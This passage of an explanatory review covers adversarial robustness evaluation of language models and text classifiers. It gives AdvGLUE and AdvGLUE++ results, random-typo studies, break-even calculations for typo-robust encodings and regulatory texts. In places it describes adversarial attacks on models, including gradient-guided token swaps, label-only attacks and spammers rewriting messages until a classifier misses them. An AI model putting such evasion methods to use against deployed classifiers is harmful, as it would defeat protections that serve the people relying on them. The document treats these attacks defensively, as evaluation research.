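| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 85.1% | 83.3% | 86.8% | 81.8% | 90.1% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.1% | 84.6% | 79.3% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.1% | 80.8% | 65.3% | 79.7% | 96.3% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.3% | 79.5% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 90.1% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.2% | 83.3% | 66.9% | 87.2% | 84.0% | 77.9% |
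| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 63.5% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.6% | 68.0% | 53.7% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 71.8% | 50.4% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 71.1% |
| Items | 148 | 78 | 121 | 148 | 81 | 576 |
| 95% margin (points) | 6–8 | 8–10 | 6–9 | 5–7 | 4–8 | 3–4 |

The MNLI percentages are consistent with a test of 121 items, so the test seems to leave out the other 162 public MNLI items, which come from kinds of text absent from the training set. With so few items, many of the differences between models are too small to trust. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is 2.1 points ahead of Gemma 4 31B on average, which could be chance, but its 14-point lead over GPT-4o is well beyond the margins of error.

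The same models did worse on AdvGLUE++:

| Model, on AdvGLUE++ | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 86.2% | 60.8% | 69.7% | 74.9% | 52.8% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.7% | 61.2% | 55.6% | 78.6% | 57.7% | 67.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 83.4% | 54.6% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 55.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.1% | 55.3% | 47.1% | 82.9% | 52.8% | 64.0% |
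| Qwen3.5-27B | 72.2% | 55.6% | 57.3% | 79.8% | 43.6% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 78.5% | 45.5% | 60.9% | 59.8% | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.8% | 48.4% | 27.6% | 60.2% | 45.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.9% | 48.9% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 46.7% | 54.1% |

The margins of error may be larger than a count of 38,054 items would imply, because many of the items are versions of the same sentence. RTE has only 277 development pairs to alter, and five attacks on three surrogates can produce up to 15 versions of each. If the versions of a pair tend to succeed or fail together, the margin of error on RTE could be as large as 6 points.

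These results add to the doubts about AdvGLUE++'s labels. Grok 4 Fast got 96.3% on AdvGLUE's RTE items but 55.0% on AdvGLUE++'s. If wrong labels alone explained this gap, about 45% of the AdvGLUE++ labels would have to be wrong. Some of the gap is probably due to real mistakes by the model, but all eight models score between 43% and 58% on AdvGLUE++'s RTE items, which is close to guessing.

Deniz and colleagues give no scores on unmodified GLUE sentences, so readers can't work out how much the alterations reduce accuracy. At one point they refer to AdvGLUE as "clean conditions", but its sentences are altered too, so the difference in accuracy between the two sets doesn't show the drop from accuracy on unmodified sentences.

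To measure how much the alterations lower accuracy, an evaluator has to run the model on the original versions of the same sentences with the same prompt. A score on unmodified sentences from another study can't replace that run. For example, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured GPT-4o at 81.5% on MNLI and 80.1% on RTE. The AdvGLUE scores are 31 points lower on MNLI and 10 points higher on RTE, but the studies used different prompts and selections of sentences, so neither difference measures the effect of the alterations.

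### A model that scores 2.6%

*aiXamine* reports a much lower score after distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Llama 3.1 8B had a combined score of 56.9% on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, while a version trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6%.

Deniz and colleagues blame the training method. The smaller model, the student, learns only from text that the larger model has written, by minimising

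$$\mathbb{E}\,[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

where x is a prompt, y is the larger model's text and p_θ is the probability that the student gives that text. This is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the larger model's exact words. The researchers argue that the student therefore becomes overconfident, and that small changes in the input can flip its answers. Other distillation methods add a second stage, in which the student writes its own text and learns from the larger model's predictions about it. This requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, and the R1 distillations omit it.

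As evidence, the researchers compared the internal states of the original and distilled models on 50 altered SST-2 prompts. On a scale where 1 means two states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the average similarity was 0.09 for the R1 version of Llama and 0.83 for a version made with IDA, a different distillation method.

Overconfidence alone is a poor explanation for a score of 2.6%. Guessing would score about 47%, averaged over four two-way tasks and one three-way task, and a model whose answers flip unpredictably should score near that. To score 2.6% while always giving a permitted label, a model would have to choose the wrong one almost every time. Reversing its answers would then score about 97% on the two-way tasks. The attacks had targeted other models, so it is hard to see how they could have caused such consistent errors.

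A more likely explanation is that most responses contained no readable label. R1-style models write out long reasoning before answering, and the test cut every response off at 2,048 tokens. If a share u of the responses is unreadable and counts as wrong, and the model is right on a share a of the rest, its score is

$$a(1-u)$$

If a is 56.9%, the original model's score, u would have to be about 95%. That is high, but it would explain why the score is so far below chance.

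It is unclear whether unreadable answers counted as errors. According to the *SST2* and *QNLI* pages of aiXamine's documentation, a program parses each response for a label, and the score is the fraction of labels that are correct. Neither page mentions responses without a label. Deniz and colleagues describe separate checks for models that ignore instructions, but they don't report the share of unreadable answers on these tests.

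Other results fit a problem with giving usable answers better than a special weakness to attacks. The distilled Llama also scored only 10.0% on a test of sentiment in rewritten styles, such as Shakespearean English, where the original model scored 79.4%. R1-Qwen3-8B, another model distilled from R1, scored 65.6% on the adversarial tests, so training on R1's text doesn't always cause such a large drop. However, the distilled Llama scored 45.8% on tests of factual accuracy, so it must have given usable answers to many of those questions.

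The comparison of internal states doesn't show whether the alterations caused the distilled model's low score, because a model about to write a long chain of reasoning may have a very different internal state from one about to write "negative". A simple test would be to run the distilled model on the unaltered sentences. If it also scored about 3% on those, the alterations would not be the cause.

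### Prompts and default answers

*DecodingTrust* shows how much a model's score can depend on the form of its answers. It reports how often each model gave an answer outside the permitted labels. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that a sentence was jumbled, and GPT-4 sometimes called a review neutral when the only options were positive and negative. With one detailed prompt, the share of such answers from GPT-3.5 rose from 2.6% on unaltered text to 9.8% on AdvGLUE. Its accuracy fell by 14.4 points, so the increase in unusable answers could explain up to half of the drop.

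The wording of the prompt can affect a model's score more than adversarial alterations do. On unaltered QQP questions, GPT-3.5 scored 85.4% with a short prompt and 61.1% with a more instructive one. With the short prompt, AdvGLUE's alterations lowered its score on that task by only 3.4 points. Averaged over tasks, the study found no significant effect of the prompt on robustness.

Even when a model gives a readable answer, it may be defaulting to one label. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, up from 52% on intact text, and kept only 22% of its lead over guessing. To remove any constant preference for one label, the researchers then subtracted each label's average score over all the items before choosing an answer. The model now kept 49% of its lead, so it had still been extracting information from the damaged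 text, but its preference for one answer had hidden this. AdvGLUE's alterations could have a similar effect, although deleting nouns is not an adversarial attack.

### Public items and training data

Anyone can download the public AdvGLUE items from Hugging Face or through TensorFlow's *adv_glue*. Companies may therefore have trained models on them, deliberately or by accident, but there is no direct evidence either way. A model that had memorised the items could score well on them without being more robust to new alterations.

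The closest evidence concerns ANLI, the source of a few AdvGLUE items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the opening passages of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round in OLMo 2's training text, but ANLI's long second sentences appeared there as rarely as MNLI's. The model had therefore probably seen the Wikipedia articles that the passages came from, but not the test itself. Having seen the passages gave models no consistent advantage on damaged sentences, but a model that has seen a whole AdvGLUE item with its label has a much more direct advantage.

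Even without leaks, a fixed test set gets easier as models improve. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdvScore* that adversarial datasets can become obsolete this way, and propose measuring whether a set is still harder for models than for people. AdvGLUE's RTE items may already be close to obsolete, since Grok 4 Fast got 78 of the 81 public ones right.

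## What the numbers say about a system in use

A company that runs a text classifier gets its inputs from customers, not from GLUE or AdvGLUE. Each input can be thought of in two steps. Someone means to write a sentence x, which has a right answer y. What reaches the model is x̃, which is either x itself or a version that a slip of the finger or an opponent has altered. Accuracy in use is then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{use}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde x)=y]$$

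where the average runs over the sentences that people actually send.

### Robust accuracy as a floor

If these sentences come from the same population as the test set, and every x̃ belongs to the perturbation set B(x), then accuracy in use cannot be lower than robust accuracy. A model that is right on every member of B(x) is also right on x̃, whether the typos are random or chosen by an opponent who has studied the model.

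BERT with agglomerative clusters, Jones and colleagues' best defended system, has an exact robust accuracy of 71.3%, averaged over six tasks. If people make only the permitted typos, it will get at least 71.3% of inputs right, give or take a sampling margin of about 1.1 points.

Attack accuracy is neither a lower bound on a system's accuracy in use nor a forecast of it. A real attacker may search better than the test did, which would push accuracy lower. Accuracy can also be much higher when nobody is attacking. Ordinary BERT scored 6.6% under a beam search, but it would do far better for a company whose customers have no reason to attack it.

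### When the conditions fail

Real inputs will break both conditions to some extent. Let ε be the share of inputs with alterations outside B(x). Let δ measure how far the population has shifted: it is the largest amount by which the share of any group of examples differs between the test population and the real one (statisticians call this the total variation distance). Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{use}}\;\ge\;\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}-\varepsilon-\delta$$

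The examples on which the model is robust are one such group, so their share can fall by at most δ. The model may then fail on some of them because the alteration is outside the set, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs. With 5% of inputs altered outside the set and a shift of 10 points, the floor is

$$71.3-5-10=56.3$$

This figure is cautious. If a new kind of sentence makes up 10% of the inputs and the other 90% still resemble the test set, the floor is 0.9 × 71.3 − 5 = 59.2%. Subtracting the full 10 points instead allows for the possibility that the model was robust on all the sentences that the new ones replaced.

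Even so, 56.3% is only about 3 points above the 53.2% that always giving the same answer would score on the unshifted tasks. The floor also differs greatly between tasks. The same deductions leave 65.7% on SST-2 but only 34.8% on RTE, which is useless for a task with two answers because random guessing would average 50%.

An ε of 5% may well be too low, because the typo rule keeps the first and last letters of each word fixed, and typists sometimes get those letters wrong. If each word has a 1% chance of such a mistake, then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of 20-word sentences contain at least one.

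One can estimate ε by having people write down what each customer probably meant, then checking the typed version against the rules. Estimating δ directly is hopeless because almost every sentence is new. It is better to label a sample of real inputs, reconstruct the intended sentences, and measure robust accuracy on those. With 500 sentences, the sampling margin is about 4 points, and it replaces the 10-point deduction as long as the inputs stay similar.

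### When the encodings pay off

The encodings lower BERT's accuracy on unmodified text by 10.1 points, so they are worth having only if enough inputs are under attack. Suppose that opponents attack a randomly chosen share s of the inputs with permitted typos, and the rest arrive unaltered. The two systems then get these shares right:

$$\text{BERT: }86.2(1-s)+6.6s\qquad\text{Encoded: }76.1(1-s)+71.3s$$

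Per 1,000 inputs, that gives:

| Inputs under attack | BERT right | Encoded system right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 862 | 761 |
| 50 | 822 | 759 |
| 135 | 755 | 755 |
| 200 | 703 | 751 |

The break-even share is BERT's lead on unmodified text divided by the sum of the two leads:

$$s^{*}=\frac{86.2-76.1}{(86.2-76.1)+(71.3-6.6)}=\frac{10.1}{74.8}=13.5\%$$

If a perfect attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 0% instead of 6.6%, the break-even share would be 12.4%. Using the encoded system's accuracy under the beam search (73.4%) instead of its robust accuracy gives a break-even share of 13.1% with BERT at 6.6%, and 12.1% with BERT at 0%. So plain BERT gives more right answers than the encoded system until opponents attack about 12% to 14% of the inputs.

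Nobody deploys an average of six tasks, though, and the break-even share differs a lot between them:

| Task | BERT's lead on unmodified text (points) | Encoded system's lead under attack (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10.7 | 72.0 | 12.9% |
| MRPC | 3.9 | 70.9 | 5.2% |
| QQP | 6.3 | 64.0 | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 15.5 | 62.1 | 20.0% |
| QNLI | 12.0 | 71.2 | 14.4% |
| RTE | 11.9 | 48.0 | 19.9% |

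The break-even share is higher when opponents are weaker. If BERT kept 40% accuracy on the attacked inputs because real opponents search less thoroughly than a program does, the average break-even share would rise from 13.5% to 24.4%.

The case for encodings weakens much more if attackers ignore the typo rule. A retrained version of the encoded system fell to 9.3% on SST-2 when the attack could change first letters. BERT scored 8.7% under the typo rule and would presumably do worse if first letters could change too. With both systems near zero, the encodings add almost no robustness to offset the 10.7 points of accuracy they lose on unmodified text.

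### Unequal costs and determined opponents

The calculation so far counts every error equally. Suppose instead that an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as any other error. The two systems have equal expected costs when

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{10.1}{64.7\,k}$$

| Cost of an error on an attacked input, relative to other errors | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 61% |
| Equal | 13.5% |
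| 10 times | 1.5% |
| 100 times | 0.16% |

A spam filter might belong in the first row, since losing a business email does more harm than letting a disguised advert through. If a single missed threat is very harmful, the encodings can be worth using even when fewer than one input in 500 is under attack.

So far, the opponents have attacked inputs at random. Suppose instead that they can see the incoming sentences and alter only those where a typo will turn a right answer into a wrong one. For the encoded system, these make up 4.8% of inputs (76.1 − 71.3), so its accuracy can't fall below 71.3%. BERT loses one right answer for every input attacked and falls to 71.3% when opponents have attacked 14.9% of inputs, so the break-even share is barely different from the share under random attack.

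The result is different if opponents write the sentences themselves. A spammer can compose messages until one gets through and then send only that one. In the extreme case, both systems fail on everything the opponents send, while BERT is right on 86.2% of the remaining inputs and the encoded system on 76.1%. BERT then has the higher overall accuracy at any share of opponent inputs below 100%. Robust accuracy is not a lower bound on accuracy here because the opponents have changed which sentences the systems receive, not just their spelling.

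Some opponents need only one success. Robust accuracy already allows for unlimited attempts with different permitted typos in the same sentence, but it doesn't allow for attempts with different sentences. If a sentence drawn from the population has a chance r of being one on which the model is robust, an opponent who tries m independent sentences succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-r^{m}$$

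With a robust accuracy of r = 71.3%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 29% for one sentence, 82% for five and 97% for ten. Most of these successes need no typos, because the encoded system gets 23.9% of unaltered sentences wrong. To keep the chance below 5% over ten attempts, r would have to be at least 99.5%, far above any robust accuracy measured for BERT on these tasks. A service facing such opponents needs other protection, such as a limit on attempts.

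### Accuracy under random typos

Most misspellings are accidents, and a tired typist doesn't search for the one typo that fools the model. For accidental noise, the natural measure is an average over typos as well as over sentences:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{noise}}(f;N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim N(x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde x)=y]$$

where N(x) is a random process that adds typos to x. Suppose a model is wrong on 1,000 of the 431,842,320 permitted versions of "the movie was miserable". Robust accuracy scores this sentence 0. If all versions were equally likely, a typist would hit one of the bad ones about twice in a million attempts, so the noise average scores it almost exactly 1.

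Jones and colleagues don't report this figure for BERT in their main results. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure it for language models on other tasks, and the losses are usually far smaller than under attack.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on French text. They took 4,200 questions from seven tasks and made two altered versions of each. The second version kept the changes from the first and added more. One third of the questions lost apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), one third lost accents, and one third got typos from neighbouring keys. In the second version, about 10% of the words were changed, or 5% for apostrophes. Two language models screened all the questions for changes in meaning, and people checked a sample.

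On the heavier versions, accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 points. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. The answers that changed from right to wrong were mostly those where the model's top two options had been close in probability. Running a spelling checker on the text beforehand recovered 0.21 to 0.92 points. Yu and colleagues never combined the three kinds of change in one question, although real messages often combine them.

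*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) reports the largest spread between models. It tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters on 500 requests to a voice assistant, and each model had to choose among 60 intents, such as playing music or setting an alarm. For the 28 models that scored above 30% on the original requests, swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. Random typos lowered them by between 1.3 and 25.9 points, depending on the model.

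These figures are probably not percentage points, although the paper calls them that. With 500 requests, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 points, so a drop of 1.3 points is impossible. The four typo drops that the text gives for individual models are all consistent with percentages of the model's correct answers. For example, Qwen2-7B-Instruct got 359 requests right, and losing 42 of those is a drop of 11.7%.

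| Model | Original requests | Published drop | With typos, if the drop is in points | With typos, if it is a share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% | 38.4% |

Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for text with many typos because its accuracy drops the least. But if the drops are shares of the original accuracy, Qwen2-7B-Instruct still gets more requests right after the typos. Either way, the two models differ by less than 2 points on a single set of random typos, which is too little to choose between them.

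Changing all text to lower case had an effect of 0.0 on all 28 models, most likely because the requests were already in lower case. The result therefore doesn't show how the models handle capital letters.

Random variation in the typos alone can change a score by about a point. Kodavali and Singh (2026) generated the altered exam questions in *LANTERN* with three random seeds and report average standard deviations of 0.47, 0.48 and 1.01 on the exam benchmark MMLU. With typos in up to half the words, one small model lost as much as 10.6% on MMLU, while another scored slightly higher on a harder version of the exam than it had without typos.

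### The choice of random typos

A system's average accuracy on noisy text depends on how the noise is generated. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MULTYPO, a typo generator for 12 languages. It replaces letters with neighbours on the local keyboard, swaps letters typed by different hands, is more likely to alter long words, and leaves numbers unchanged. English readers judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for typos generated without regard to keyboard layout.

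They also compared MULTYPO with real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history, using one model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, in up to four languages. XNLI is an entailment task like MNLI, and MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems. The percentages in the headings are typo rates.

| Source of typos | XNLI, 10% | XNLI, 40% | XNLI, 70% | MGSM, 10% | MGSM, 40% | MGSM, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
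| Ignoring the keyboard | 56.3 | 48.8 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia corrections | 57.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| MULTYPO | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

The source of the typos hardly matters on XNLI at a typo rate of 10%, but on the mathematics problems at 70%, the same model scores 38.8% with one source and 12.0% with another. Zhao and colleagues say that MULTYPO usually falls between the other two sources, but across all five tasks it did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons. Its typos may therefore be too mild, although the Wikipedia corrections also include some that change a word's meaning. None of the three sources imitates a touchscreen with automatic correction, which tends to produce wrong words instead of misspelled ones.

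Tests with random noise also understate the damage an attacker can do. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens at random positions in Wikipedia text, choosing the replacements either at random or with HotFlip, a gradient search. They measured each model's prediction error as the average negative log-probability it gave each token. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's error rose from 3.92 to 4.81 with random replacements and to 5.38 with HotFlip. HotFlip did more damage than random replacement in all six models they tested. A real attacker could also choose which positions to change, so its advantage over random noise would be larger.

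An average can also hide low accuracy for one group of users. If a system is 85% accurate for 90% of users and 55% accurate for the other 10%, who may have dyslexia or be writing in a second language, its average accuracy is still 82%. Reporting accuracy separately at several typo rates, and for each group where the data allow it, would reveal the difference.

Accidental typos also affect the earlier choice. If they lower ordinary BERT's accuracy by 3 points on unattacked inputs and don't affect the encoded system, the break-even share falls from 13.5% to 9.9%. But the encoded system could easily lose more accuracy than BERT, since it has no defence against a typo in the first or last letter of a word.

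### What none of the accuracies covers

All these measurements keep the task, the model and everything around it fixed, and in a working system each of these can change.

A change of topic can affect accuracy more than typos do. The best of the 41 models scored 71.8% on voice-assistant requests with 60 intents. The best score on questions to a fantasy cricket service, with 53 intents, was 53.7%. Since the number of intents is similar, the 18-point difference must come mostly from the subject, the way customers write, or the labels.

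A language model's prompt is part of the system being tested. Rewording the prompt alone changed GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered QQP questions by 24 points, so a robustness figure measured with one prompt doesn't apply to another.

The software around the model can raise or lower accuracy. A spelling checker may correct a typo before the text reaches the model, or change a rare name into the wrong word. A limit on output length can lower accuracy more than typos do. One small reasoning model scored 0% on the voice-assistant requests because Ganesh and colleagues limited its output to 20 tokens, and it used them all on reasoning before it could answer.

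Human review can catch errors, but many systems send an answer to a person only when the model's confidence is low. Noise can change how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. In the French study, when Qwen3-14B was about 46% confident, it was right 50.9% of the time on the original text and 33.6% on the heavily altered text. If an attack left the model wrong but highly confident, no person would review the answer.

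Finally, the measurements have to be repeated after every model update, because the old model's figures don't show how the new one will perform. For example, replacing Qwen2-7B-Instruct with the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would have lowered accuracy on the original requests by 9.4 points and made the system less sensitive to typos.

### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of all three, and their instructions for use must declare their accuracy levels and metrics. The article sets no minimum and names no metric, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

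The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Of the figures here, accuracy under realistic noise matches this requirement most closely. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and lists adversarial examples among the threats to address where appropriate. To show this resilience, a provider would need at least attack accuracy, and preferably a proved lower bound on robust accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, treats both requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance, and draws on machine-learning research to examine how hard they may be to implement.

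These duties do not apply yet. An amendment has moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I), the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a non-binding guide to robustness. One of its examples is a text classifier that detects false reports. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words at random using a general Spanish word list, and checks whether the answers stay stable. This random-noise test is weak for this purpose because people who file false reports have a motive to search for wording that gets past the classifier. A random word can also change the right answer. AESIA warns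 that such guarantees hold only for the samples tested. It expects the draft European standard prEN 18229-2 to become the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, provides a voluntary vocabulary for describing attacks. It classifies them by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacks on BERT are "evasion" attacks in this scheme. TextGrad is a white-box attack because it uses the model's gradients, and PivotAttack is a black-box attack because it uses only the labels the model predicts. The document doesn't cover accidental failures or recommend how much risk to accept. In a separate presentation, Vassilev says that organisations can't maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness together and must set priorities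 for each use. The break-even share is one way to set those priorities numerically.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network, like the proofs behind certified accuracy. The series describes how to carry out an assessment, but whoever is responsible for the system decides what level of robustness is acceptable.

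### What a robustness report should state

None of these texts specifies the perturbation set or the measure, so a reader depends on the provider to describe them. The table lists what a usable report should state, with entries for the encoded system on SST-2.

| What to state | BERT with agglomerative clusters on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| The exact system, including any prompt and text processing | BERT, fine-tuned on encoded text, behind a table of 100,000 words |
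| The test examples and where they come from | 1,821 sentences from film reviews |
| The changes allowed | One edit in each word, with the first and last letters fixed |
| How often those changes alter the right answer for human readers | Not measured |
| Standard accuracy, with its margin | 83.1%, plus or minus 1.7 points |
| Accuracy of a constant answer | 50.9%, on the development set |
| Accuracy under realistic noise, with the typo rate and number of seeds | Not in the main results |
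| Attack accuracy, with the attack and its limits | 82.1% under a beam search of width five |
| Robust accuracy or a proved lower bound | 80.7%, from an exhaustive check |
| Accuracy under changes just outside the set | 9.3% when an attack may alter first letters, on a retrained version |
| Share of unusable answers | None, since the classifier always gives a label |

For a language model, the last row of the table can determine the result, and the first row should include the model's version, sampling settings and output length limit. The provider should also publish the outcome for each example so that others can recalculate the figures for the kinds of input they expect.
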